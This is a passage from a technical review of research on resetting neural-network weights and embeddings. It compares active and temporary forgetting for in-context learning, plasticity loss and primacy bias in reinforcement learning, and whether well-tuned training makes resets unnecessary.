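Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, that in-context learning can fade. They trained networks to label handwritten characters. Each character always had the same label in training, and the input also included labelled examples of it, so a network could either store the labels or copy them from context. The networks first learned to copy, then gradually lost this ability while their training error kept falling. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that is closely related to weight decay, seemed to preserve the ability. But Singh, Chan and colleagues tested copying on familiar characters. Anand and colleagues found that the structural ability can disappear even when a network still uses context for words it knows.

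### A task with two solutions

To control what a network could memorise, Anand and colleagues built an artificial language with 10,000 words, most of them either nouns or adjectives, plus the word "is". Each input was a three-word sentence in one of two orders, such as "dog is happy" or "is happy dog", followed by its noun or adjective as a query. If the query was the noun, the correct output was the adjective followed by the noun twice ("happy dog dog"). If it was the adjective, the output was the adjective three times. The network had to identify the query's class and copy the right words in the right order.

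The network could get a word's class from memory or from the sentence, since the word right after "is" is always the adjective. To make memory slightly less reliable, Anand and colleagues let 10% of the words serve as either class. A network that stored one class per word would get about half of those wrong, limiting its accuracy to 95%, while the positional rule can reach 100%. Without ambiguous words, no in-context solution emerged. The tests used only unambiguous words, so that either strategy could score 100%.

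Word frequency followed a Zipf distribution, in which the r-th most common word appears with frequency proportional to 1/r^α. A larger α makes the distribution more uneven. At α = 1.5, the largest value in these experiments, the most common tenth of the vocabulary accounts for about 98% of word occurrences in the training sentences. A network can therefore score very well overall while failing on most of its vocabulary.

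Active forgetting changes which solution keeps working. Suppose 1,000 training steps move the embedding of "dog" into a region that the body treats as "noun". The reset gives "dog" a new random embedding, so the body can no longer infer the word's class from the embedding's location. The body cannot store its own list of nouns either, because it can identify a word only by its embedding. The positional rule still works because it never depended on what the embedding contained. Updates that strengthen the rule therefore accumulate across resets, while updates that help the body read classes stored in the embeddings stop being useful.

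Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) make the same point more formally in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, where they describe in-context rules by the changes that don't affect them. A rule such as "return the word that followed this one earlier" still works if every word in the vocabulary is consistently swapped with another, but a memorised association works only if the swap preserves it. Resetting the embeddings has roughly the same effect as such a swap, so only in-context rules keep working afterwards.

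### Comparing four training methods

The table summarises Anand and colleagues' results with 10,000 words and the steepest skew. Random words are ones whose embeddings the network has never encountered.

| Training | Frequent words | Rare words | Random words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Correct, using the stored class | Near zero | Fails |
| Stronger L2 regularisation | Correct | Poor | Fails |
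| Active forgetting | Correct, using context | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| Temporary forgetting | Correct, mostly using the stored class | Near perfect | Near perfect |

With ordinary training, the network had the structural ability for a while, as in the MultiBERTs, but then lost it at every skew tested. With a gentler skew, it still used context for familiar words. At α = 1.5 it lost that ability too, and could handle little beyond the words it had memorised.

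Active forgetting preserved the structural ability at every skew, but it worked slowly where the data most favoured memorising, because the network could relearn something about very common words in the thousand steps between resets. At α = 1.5, the network needed almost 60,000 steps, or nearly 60 resets, before it relied more on context than on memorised information for frequent words.

Raising the L2 weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 made little or no difference to rare and random words, but two strengths in one setting are not enough to rule out regularisation. Its effect may also depend on which weights it penalises. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) analyses a very simple model in which in-context learning persists if nothing penalises the attention weights, which control what parts of the input the network uses. Penalising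 those weights can make in-context learning fade once the network has memorised enough of its data.

### Choosing when to stop

Active forgetting prevents the network from ever keeping anything useful in its embeddings. Temporary forgetting avoids this by resetting the embeddings every k steps for only the first N steps.

N sets the balance between the two strategies. With a very large N, the network uses context for every word, as it does under active forgetting. This is probably because a network with a well-established rule makes few errors when the resets stop, so there is little pressure to store word classes. With a smaller N, the network stores the classes of frequent words and keeps the positional rule for rare and random ones, a combination that Anand and colleagues call dual process learning. If N is too small, the network only sometimes keeps its structural ability.

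The embeddings fit this account. After ordinary training, nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from where random embeddings lie. After active forgetting, they did not separate. After temporary forgetting, frequent nouns and adjectives had separated, but the embeddings of rare words still resembled random ones, so the body received similar input for new and rare words. In ordinary training, the structural ability also disappeared around the time a word's class could be read from its embedding.

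Anand and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small text-generating network that matched 1,600 tokens to labels. Resetting every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 preserved the structural ability. The network also kept about 90% of its ability to recall the labels of common tokens from memory, an ability that active forgetting had removed entirely. In the main experiments, however, they searched for the best k and N for each word distribution, which would be difficult when training a large model.

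### The GPT-2 experiment

Anand and colleagues also tried to give the structural ability to an already trained model, GPT-2 large. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps. At every step they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings, then restored the original embedding table after the update. They call this probabilistic temporary forgetting.

On the syllogism task with an unseen token as X, accuracy rose from 2% to 92.7%. With ordinary letters, it barely changed (93.3% to 92.3%). Fine-tuning on the same text without random embeddings left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance.

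The improvement is large, and performance on the ordinary version of the task drops only slightly. But the procedure differs from a usual weight reset because it always restores the learned embeddings, so the model loses nothing stored in them. It is closer to dropout or adding noise to the input, since it trains the body on unfamiliar embeddings. If that training is enough to produce the improvement, erasing stored facts may not be what makes active forgetting work.

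The test is also narrow. It uses a single form of syllogism, and the model only has to choose one familiar letter over another, without ever having to write the unseen word.

### Unseen words that become indistinguishable

The most direct follow-up, *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026), tested models that do have to write unseen words. It trained 10-layer networks on logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?", with up to 20 symbols per problem. The networks had to write out their reasoning before answering. Each problem used symbols drawn at random from a set of 150 to 9,600, and another 100 never appeared in training.

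A symbol in this task has no fixed meaning for a network to memorise. But ordinary networks failed when an unseen symbol appeared, and Lazić and colleagues identified two reasons.

One problem is that training teaches a network never to write an unused symbol, because such a symbol is never the correct next word. The network often left unseen symbols out of its reasoning or wrote familiar ones in their place. To counter this, Lazić and colleagues added copy attention, which lets the network copy a symbol's embedding directly from the input to the output.

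The other is that the embeddings of unused symbols collapse toward a single point, so the network cannot tell one unseen symbol from another. Many models use the same table to read words and to write them, so the collapse affects both. For plain gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues proved this limit on the distance between the embeddings of two unused symbols:

distance after a step ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × distance before

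Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, η is the learning rate, r is the maximum size of the network's final-layer activity, and p is the highest probability the network gives to either symbol on any training example. Once the network fits its data well, p is close to zero and the factor in brackets falls below one. For instance, with λ = 0.1, η = 0.1 and p near zero, the distance shrinks by 1% per step, and less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps.

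In experiments with AdamW, a more common training method, the collapse appeared even without weight decay, and stronger weight decay made it worse. So there is reason to doubt that extra weight decay could restore performance on unseen words.

Lazić and colleagues then compared four ways of treating the embeddings, with and without copy attention. Resets came every 100 steps.

| Embeddings | Standard network | With copy attention |
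| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained normally | Fails on unseen symbols | Handles one unseen symbol if training used 9,600; fails if all are unseen |
| Frozen at their random starting values | Works | Works better, or with fewer training symbols |
| Reset throughout training | Works if training used enough symbols | Works |
| Reset for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Works unless training used only 150 symbols |

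The result with frozen embeddings is the most useful for interpreting resets, because a network with frozen embeddings never forgets anything, yet it also handled unseen symbols. Freezing and resetting both make the body work with distinct random embeddings and stop it from relying on lasting information in them. So the benefit in this task does not depend on repeatedly destroying and relearning something, contrary to what the forget-and-relearn hypothesis would suggest. However, freezing is a poor option for a general language model because it considerably increased the error on ordinary web text.

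The last row conflicts with the result from Anand and colleagues, whose networks kept the structural ability after the resets stopped. Their task had only two content words per sentence and needed no chain of reasoning. They had also searched for good values of k and N, while Lazić and colleagues tried only two temporary schedules, with resets every 100 or 1,000 steps. The conflict still shows that the lasting effect of temporary forgetting depends on the task and the type of network.

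Lazić and colleagues present the collapse as an explanation for why active forgetting works. This explanation fits their own experiments better than those of Anand and colleagues, who inserted new random embeddings at test time, because random embeddings are easy to tell apart. The difficulty of writing unseen words probably does apply to the artificial language, where the network had to copy random words into its answer. A score of zero there could mean either that the network had lost the positional rule or that it could still identify the word's class but could not write the word.

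### Why the in-context strategy fades

Resets of this kind would be unnecessary if ordinary training did not abandon the in-context strategy, and several groups have studied why it does.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch from generalising to memorising as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In one of its tasks, a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. Training uses a fixed number of urns. A memorising network works out which of the known urns it is seeing, while a generalising one estimates the mix of colours from the draws so far. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns but requires a more complex solution. Early in training, the network generalises because that solution is simpler. Later, the small advantage in accuracy from memorising adds up until it outweighs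 the extra complexity. With more urns, the switch comes later, and the delay grows faster than the number of urns.

If this account is right, each embedding reset undoes the memorising solution's progress, and in-context learning could start fading again once the resets stop, provided that training runs long enough and memorising still gives an advantage. The experiments with temporary forgetting ran for tens of thousands of steps, which is short compared with the training of a large model. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result. In its simplified model, which chooses between the two strategies, properties of the data determine whether in-context learning appears and later disappears.

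The two strategies compete, but learning one can also help a network learn the other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that the strategies shared most of the second layer of a two-layer network. The one that eventually dominated was a hybrid that used stored knowledge to decide which label in the input to copy. When the researchers changed the data so that only the in-context strategy could work, the network struggled to learn it. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network that had ended up with the hybrid. Making memorisation useless can therefore also slow the learning of the in-context strategy, which may partly explain why active forgetting takes so long on skewed data.

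Singh and colleagues also made in-context learning last without resets. In their original data, the labelled example in the input was a different drawing of the character that the network had to label. When they used the same drawing for both, copying became as accurate as remembering, and the in-context strategy persisted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one. This may be simpler than a reset for a developer who can control the training data, but it is less practical for ordinary text, where nobody can ensure that the context always contains the answer.

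### Known locations and small scale

The embedding resets worked in tasks where the researchers knew in advance what the shortcut was and roughly where the network would store it. The shortcut was a fact about a single word, and the obvious place to store such a fact is the word's embedding. Other knowledge is spread more widely. Singh and colleagues (2025) found a hybrid strategy in which the associations between characters and labels were stored across several attention heads, the units that select information from the input. When Anand and colleagues tracked grammatical information in the MultiBERTs, word class moved into the earliest layers as training went on, but information about how words depend on one another never moved all the way down to the embeddings. Resetting the embeddings would leave shortcuts that rely on such knowledge largely in place.

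Even in a simple task, it can be hard to guess which embeddings to reset or freeze. Resetting or freezing only the embeddings of the logic symbols worked less well than doing the same to the whole embedding table. Lazić and colleagues had expected the symbols alone to be enough, since those were the words that changed, and they could not explain the result.

New names also rarely reach a language model as unseen tokens, because the model splits them into familiar pieces. Lazić and colleagues tested this case with symbols made of several letters. Their networks handled new combinations of letters well, but did worse when a symbol was even one letter longer than any in training. Every letter was familiar, so embedding collapse could not be the cause. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), a language model got much worse at using facts in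 its input when nonsense words replaced the names of celebrities. The paper suggests that the model had no useful expectations about the nonsense words, but leaves a systematic test to later work. It is unclear whether embedding resets would help with either problem.

Anand and colleagues left open whether temporary forgetting can work in large-scale pretraining. Their main network had six layers and embeddings of 64 numbers. The largest related experiment used active forgetting for its original purpose, helping models adapt to new languages. In *Exploring Pretraining via Active Forgetting for Improving Cross Lingual Transfer*, Aggarwal, Sathe and Sitaram (2024) trained text-generating models with 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters on about 10 billion tokens, then adapted them to 14 new languages. The models with resets did better than those without on six of seven multilingual tests.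 They did not examine whether the models used stored facts or context, and they note that larger models still need testing.

The problem may become milder as models grow. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that the developers deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues measured how similar these tokens' embeddings were, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The average was 0.78 in the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.24 in the one with 27 billion, compared with 0.09 and 0.01 for ordinary tokens. The similarity seemed to slow learning in the smaller model. Fine-tuning it to solve logic problems took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy when the symbols in the problems were unused tokens, and about 500 when they were letters or adjectives.

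## The view that resets restore a network's ability to learn

A network that trains for a long time on changing data can become worse at learning, and a reset often restores much of the lost ability. Many researchers think this recovery explains most of the effect of resets. On this view, a reset helps the network learn but does not favour general rules over memorised answers. The evidence comes mainly from image classifiers that receive their data in instalments, and from reinforcement learning, where the training data change as the program's behaviour improves.

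### Starting from a half-trained network

A company that collects new data every day would like to continue training yesterday's model, because this takes much less time than training a new one. This is called warm-starting, and Ash and Adams found that it produces worse models than training from scratch. They split each of several image collections into random halves, trained a network on one half until it stopped improving, and then trained it on all the images. They trained another network from new random weights on all the images. The table gives the test accuracy of an 18-layer network.

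| Dataset | Fresh start | Warm start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The images were split into halves at random, so a change in the kind of image cannot explain the gap. Even a few epochs of training on the first half reduced the final accuracy. When images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap widened as the dataset grew.

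Ash and Adams then tested ordinary remedies. They tried every combination of three learning rates and four batch sizes (the number of examples per update) across the two rounds. Some warm-started networks matched fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had so little in common with the weights they started from that the first round of training was in effect lost. L2 regularisation and two other kinds of regularisation raised accuracy but did not close the gap.

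Ash and Adams applied shrink-and-perturb, a partial reset that shrinks every weight and adds a little noise, each time 1,000 new images arrived. When they multiplied the old weights by 0.6, the network matched the accuracy of a network trained from scratch and trained much faster. Stronger shrinking gave better accuracy than training from scratch and still saved time.

Their explanation concerns gradients, which determine how training changes each weight to reduce the error. A network that has already fitted half its images makes almost no error on them, so those images produce small gradients. The new images produce much larger gradients and dominate the next round of training. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about familiar images, which increases their error and their gradients, so old and new images influence training more equally. However, lower confidence cannot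 be the whole explanation, because shrinking only the last layer also reduces confidence but did not solve the problem.

On CIFAR-10, the warm-started network fitted its training images as well as the fresh one did, but it had lost the tendency to find a solution that works on new images. Later work on plasticity nevertheless often cites these experiments as an early example of a network losing its ability to learn. Ash and Adams suggest that the first round of training may rule out the solutions that explain the data most naturally, and that shrink-and-perturb makes them accessible again. This is closer to the selection view than to the idea that resets simply repair the network.

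### Plasticity loss and its proposed causes

In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) distinguish plasticity loss from the warm-start problem. Plasticity loss is usually a decline in how well a network can fit its current training data, whereas the warm-start problem affects only performance on new data. Plasticity loss also differs from overfitting, in which a network improves on its training data at the expense of new data. Curing plasticity loss should improve performance on both kinds of data.

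*Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2025) describes a standard demonstration in which a network learns a sequence of tasks, each with 10,000 handwritten digits whose pixels follow a new scrambled order. Every task is equally hard, yet the network's average accuracy falls from one task to the next, while more and more of its neurons output zero for every example. With the common ReLU activation, a neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every example, training doesn't correct the neuron's weights, and it usually keeps outputting zero.

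Plasticity can also be measured directly. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp add small random offsets to a network's current outputs and train the network for a fixed number of steps to match the new targets. They then calculate:

plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.10, plasticity is 0.8. If training barely reduces the error, plasticity is close to zero.

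The cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. Besides silent neurons, researchers have linked it to growing weights, less varied activity, and changes in the shape of the error surface. However, *AltNet* and Farias and Jozefiak both cite work by Lyle and colleagues showing that for each of these signs, an experimenter can construct a case where the link disappears or reverses. In their experiments, Juliani and Ash found that weight size and the number of silent neurons both tracked performance, but gradient size alone did not.

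Farias and Jozefiak proved that resets help in one very simple case, a single ReLU neuron facing a series of tasks chosen by an adversary who knows its starting weights. They measured regret, which is how much worse the neuron does than the best possible weights for each task. Under ordinary training, average regret never falls to zero, even with L2 regularisation, but it shrinks toward zero over time with an idealised rule for when to reset. Ordinary training fails because weights learned for one task can be a hopeless starting point for the next. A single neuron cannot memorise a table of answers, so resets help here only by giving it a better starting point.

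### Reinforcement learning and the replay buffer

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by observing situations, choosing actions and sometimes receiving rewards. Its policy is the network that chooses actions. Many agents also have a value network, which predicts how much reward will follow. Even when the task stays the same, the data change throughout training because the agent reaches new situations as its policy improves. The targets that the value network is trained to predict also change, because they depend partly on its own earlier predictions.

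Many agents keep a replay buffer, a log of past situations, actions and rewards, and train repeatedly on samples from it. This makes better use of experience, which can be slow or expensive to collect with a real robot. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per step in the environment. Raising it extracts more from each experience, but also makes the agent train heavily on its earliest experiences while the buffer contains little else.

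### Overtraining on early experience

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents overfit their early experiences in a way that damages later learning, which they call primacy bias. To show an extreme case, they trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run, updating it 100,000 times on its first 100 data points before resuming normal training. Almost a million steps later, the agent still had not recovered. They repeated the experiment with 11 strengths of L2 regularisation, and none helped.

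A poor agent also collects poor data, so the data might be what keeps it from improving. To test this, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that was failing because of a high replay ratio and gave its replay buffer to an agent with new random weights. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. This is probably the clearest evidence for the repair view, because the failing agent already had good enough data, and new weights were enough to learn from it.

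To fix this, they re-initialise the last few layers of the agent's networks at intervals and keep the buffer. They tested the method on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which the agent gets only a small amount of play, and on simulated robots and other control tasks. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results. On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

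| Task and agent | What they reset | Without resets | With resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari 100k (SPR) | Last of 5 layers | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Control from body measurements (SAC) | Every layer | 501 | 656 |
| Control from images (DrQ) | Last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |

Each figure uses the best settings found for that agent, with or without resets. The plain Atari average rose even more, from 0.578 to 0.911, but more than half of that gain comes from one game, Up N Down, where the score rose from about 8,900 to 60,200. Resets made the agent worse in Pong.

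Ordinary regularisation did not produce these gains. L2 regularisation lowered SAC's score from 501 to 412, and dropout lowered it to 219. Both also lowered DrQ's score. Resetting layers to their original random values worked almost as well as drawing new ones, so the gains did not come from replacing unlucky starting values.

### How the buffer lets an agent recover

Performance drops after a reset, but the agent can return to its earlier level within a few thousand steps because the buffer still contains all its past experience. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. They compare the buffer to a model of the world, since it keeps a record of which actions led to which results even though the agent forgets how it used to behave. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental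 Design* (2025) notes that training after a full reset resembles learning from a ready-made dataset, except that the agent keeps adding to it.

Resets can restore an agent's ability to learn from successes it has already had. In one run of a task where the agent had to swing up a pole, it reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but learned nothing from these successes. Its value network had collapsed to a useless solution, and ordinary training could not correct this. With resets, the agent learned a near-optimal policy.

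The buffer also limits how far a reset can change an agent's strategy. Suppose the exit of a maze has always been next to a green wall, so walking to the green wall has always brought a reward. After a reset, the new network trains on the same records, in which the green wall predicts the reward as well as the exit does, so it can easily learn the same shortcut again. A reset can help the agent use information that the old network ignored, but it adds no evidence to distinguish the shortcut from the intended rule.

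### More learning from the same experience

The benefit of resets depends strongly on the replay ratio. The table shows SAC's score on the control tasks at different ratios.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, the average was lower with resets, although the margins of error overlap. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled the average. The repair view predicts this pattern because light training does little damage, so a reset erases more than it restores, whereas heavy training does enough damage for a reset to help.

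D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues built on this result in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*. They trained agents with about ten times as many updates as usual and reset them more often at higher replay ratios, which significantly improved performance on Atari 100k and the control tasks. In their account, each update uses up some of a network's ability to learn and generalise, and at a high replay ratio that ability runs out before the agent has collected enough data. The 2025 survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* gives 128 as the highest replay ratio reported for their agents.

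How much an agent needs resets depends on the rest of its design. *SimBa* (2024) describes a network architecture whose performance kept improving without resets as the replay ratio rose from 2 to 16, though resets improved it further. Another agent, BRO, learned nothing meaningful without resets. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* describes an agent that can use five updates per step without resets because it normalises its weights and internal activity.

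### Resetting individual neurons and weights

A full reset erases the useful parts of a network along with the rest, so several methods try to replace only the parts that have stopped being useful.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) presents continual backpropagation, a method that estimates how useful each neuron is and resets the least useful ones. A reset neuron gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so it does not affect the network's output until training changes the outgoing weights. The method exempts the neuron from further resets for a set number of updates, because it would otherwise look useless and be reset again immediately. A related method, ReDo, resets neurons whose average activity is low compared with others in the same layer.

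Farias and Jozefiak argue against using a single threshold for all neurons, because some respond to rare features and are normally quiet. Their method, self-normalised resets, compares each neuron with its own past. A neuron that usually fires on half of all inputs has less than a 1% chance of staying silent for seven inputs in a row, so a silence of that length suggests that it has died. For a neuron that usually fires on one input in a hundred, equally strong evidence would require about 460 silent inputs in a row. The method did better than its competitors across several image benchmarks, and its results depended less on the choice of settings.

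Other methods act on individual weights. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, found that resetting the least useful weights preserved plasticity better than resetting whole neurons when the network was small or used layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer. In larger networks without layer normalisation, the two approaches worked equally well. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) adds that a reset weight can take the average of the starting distribution instead of a new random value. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes a method that pulls every weight slightly toward its starting value at each update, so that weights the task does not need drift back without a sudden reset.

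These methods strengthen the case that resets can restore learning without selecting a strategy. If a neuron never activates on the training data, replacing it with one whose outgoing weights are zero does not change the network's answers on that data, so whatever the network has memorised is still there immediately after the reset. Training accuracy has not fallen, so by Zhou and colleagues' definition the network has forgotten nothing. The benefit of such a reset therefore cannot come from damaging memorised answers more than general rules. The argument is weaker for neurons that are only less active than others, since replacing them may remove something the network was using.

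### Performance collapses and agents with several networks

An agent that has just lost its policy behaves badly until it recovers. This may not matter in a simulation, but it could be dangerous for a robot or a vehicle. The reward lost during recovery can also exceed what the reset gains. *AltNet* measured the average return (total reward) over all of training, including recovery periods. Full resets lowered the average from 614 to 527 in a running cheetah task at one update per step, but raised it from 241 to 686 in the four-legged running task at four updates per step.

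One remedy is to keep several networks and reset them in turn. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) describes an agent that does this. Each network proposes an action, and the agent favors actions with higher predicted reward. The agent avoided the collapses in performance that plain resets caused in the example tasks, and it solved a navigation task that neither the ordinary agent nor the agent with plain resets could learn.

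*AltNet* reports that these ensembles still suffer sharp drops, because a network can influence the agent's actions soon after its reset. AltNet uses two networks, one that acts and one that only learns from the shared buffer. At fixed intervals they swap roles and the network that was acting gets new random weights, so a newly reset network never controls the agent. Averaged over four tasks and two replay ratios, AltNet's return was about 38% higher than that of ordinary SAC, 12% higher than with standard resets and 6% higher than with the ensemble. A version with the same total number of parameters as a single SAC network did about as well, so the gain did not come from having more parameters.

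When the researchers stopped AltNet's resets after 400,000 steps, its performance declined, even though it had nearly levelled off by then. This is hard to explain on the selection view, because if the resets had led the agent to a better and more stable strategy, the benefit should have lasted. The resets look more like regular maintenance. Anand and colleagues found a different result with language models, where the ability to handle unseen words often survived after the embedding resets stopped. Unlike an agent's data, however, their data did not change during training.

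AltNet also works for on-policy agents, which learn only from the experience that their current policy produces and have no replay buffer. On a simulated ant-like robot, an ordinary on-policy agent reached moderate performance and then got worse. Full resets without a buffer caused performance collapses, whereas AltNet reached nearly twice the ordinary agent's performance and kept it. The learning network could take over because it had trained on the same fresh experience as the acting network.

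### Resets that do not help

Juliani and Ash tested several remedies with on-policy agents, mostly in a small grid world where the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. Training ran in rounds, and between rounds they scrambled the pixels, replaced the mazes or added new mazes to the old ones. Resetting the last layer, which had worked well on Atari, failed in all three conditions. A method that adds a newly initialised output layer alongside the old one did worse than no remedy. The most successful methods acted on the whole network, either by pulling its weights toward their starting values or by applying a weak form of shrink-and-perturb at every update.

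Resets can also be applied to the wrong network. Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then train on experience it generates. In *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023) found that resetting the policy and value networks of one such agent, MBPO, made it worse. These networks had little opportunity to overfit because they trained mostly on a large supply of slightly noisy generated experience. The world model, by contrast, trained on scarce real data, and performance fell significantly when Qiao and colleagues trained the world model five times as often as usual.

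Resetting part of the world model instead improved performance on three of four tasks. The improved model also better predicted the experience of a separately trained, near-optimal agent, so its improvement extended beyond its own data. For DreamerV2, a different agent with a world model, the gain on control tasks (from 762 to 783) was well within the margin of error.

Noise also affects how much resets help. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp added random noise to the observations or actions of SAC agents in three control tasks. Averaged over the tasks, agents with resets did better than those without at every noise level, and their advantage grew as observation noise increased. But the benefit came from the two harder tasks, and on one of them it disappeared at the highest level of observation noise.

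Combining resets with layer normalisation worked less well than resets alone at every level of observation noise. Agents with both kept losing a little plasticity after each reset, while those with resets alone eventually almost stopped losing it. The worst failures happened mainly because the ordinary agent's value network began to predict absurdly high rewards and training never recovered, not because of gradual plasticity loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite a 2024 study by Hussing and colleagues that attributes primacy bias to this kind of runaway prediction rather than to overfitting. If that is right, what looks like an agent relying too heavily on early training is often a numerical failure, and fixing it doesn't involve choosing between memorising and generalising.

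### Whether the repaired agent has a different strategy

After a reset, an agent that had learned a shortcut suited to a few early situations seems to learn behaviour that works more widely. But nearly all of these experiments score the agent on the task it trained on, so a higher score could come from a more general strategy, a more accurate version of the old one, or a value network that no longer fails.

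Restoring a network's ability to learn is not enough to make it behave better in new settings. When Juliani and Ash added layer normalisation, their agents stopped losing plasticity on the training mazes. The effect on unseen mazes was inconsistent, and in the scrambled-pixel condition these agents did significantly worse than agents with no remedy. Adding weak shrink-and-perturb, a partial reset, to the layer normalisation solved both problems, so some kinds of partial reset may improve both learning and generalisation.

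The best evidence that a reset can change what an agent relies on comes from Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their first experiments, they trained an image classifier for 1,000 epochs on flawed data, such as images with wrong labels that they gradually corrected, and then for another 1,500 epochs on the full, correct data. Its training accuracy ended up almost normal, but its accuracy on new images remained considerably below normal.

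They then trained a new network, with random weights, to copy the old network's answers to the training images, a method called distillation. The new network never saw the true labels, but it did as well on new images as a network that had trained on good data throughout. The old and new networks gave nearly the same answers to the training images but had learned different features, and only the new network's features generalised well.

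Igl and colleagues attribute this to "legacy features", moderately useful features that a network tends to reuse instead of learning better ones. They tested this by varying how flawed the early data were. Features that were almost useless for the final task did little lasting harm, and the most harmful ones were good enough to support about 60% accuracy. A network that had lost its ability to learn should have struggled in both cases, so they conclude that silent neurons and similar damage were not the main cause. This is a problem for the view that resets only repair the network, because it suggests that a reset can also help by removing an adequate but inferior solution.

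Igl and colleagues' method for agents, ITER, repeatedly distils the current policy into a new network and continues training that network. They tested it on six video games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically, using 500 levels for training and new levels for testing. ITER raised the average score on new levels, even though all the agents already used weight decay. In Climber, it raised the score on new levels but not on the training levels. A general improvement in learning would normally raise both scores, so the new network had probably learned features that depended less on the particular training levels. In BigFish, both scores rose, which either view can explain.

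These results do not show that resets lead agents to general algorithms. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so a cue that was reliable in training was probably reliable in the test. ITER also trains each new network to imitate the old one, so it would pass on any preference for green walls. A conflict test that moved the maze's exit away from the green wall would show whether the agent had learned to look for the exit or the wall, but none of these experiments includes a test of this kind.

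## The view that well-tuned training makes resets unnecessary

Resets may look useful only because the training they are compared with was poor. Zaidi and colleagues tested this by training more than 15,000 image classifiers, with and without resets, while adding the usual protections against overfitting one at a time. Resets helped considerably when those protections were missing, but added almost nothing once all of them were in place and tuned, except when some training labels were wrong.

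### Adding protections one at a time

Every network in the table below trained on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, so the reset methods got no extra training. Zaidi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, as well as the number of resets for the reset methods. Data augmentation meant randomly flipping and shifting the training images.

| Protections in use | No resets | Layerwise resets | Shrink-and-perturb |
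| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.5% | 61.0% | 63.1% |
| Augmentation | 70.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Augmentation and a declining learning rate | 71.2% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| Both of these and weight decay | 77.9% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Without protections such as augmentation, shrink-and-perturb raised accuracy by 7.6 points, and any number of stages from 2 to 25 beat ordinary training. Augmentation alone raised accuracy by twice as much. With all the protections in place, each increase in the number of stages lowered accuracy. Results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. Shrink-and-perturb raised accuracy from 83.8% to 88.8% without protections, but with all of them it scored 94.7%, compared with 95.0% for ordinary training.

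Tiny ImageNet was a partial exception. Shrink-and-perturb again made no difference under full protection (58.9% against 59.1%), but accuracy rose to 61.0% when each stage's network also learned from the previous one by distillation. Distillation brought no such gain on the CIFAR datasets.

Zaidi and colleagues also repeated the warm-starting experiment of Ash and Adams. Without protections, the warm-started network did worse than one trained from scratch, and shrink-and-perturb beat both. With full protection, all three did about equally well. The warm-starting gap also disappeared on ImageNet. Ash and Adams had found that several kinds of regularisation failed to close the gap, so closing it may take a tuned combination.

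Gains from resets over an untuned baseline are risky to trust. Zaidi and colleagues trained networks with 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. With the lowest learning rate and no weight decay, ordinary training reached 67.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and shrink-and-perturb reached 74.0%. With a high learning rate and moderate weight decay, ordinary training did better, reaching 77.7% compared with 75.8% for shrink-and-perturb. An experimenter who tried only the first combination would report a gain of more than six points from resets.

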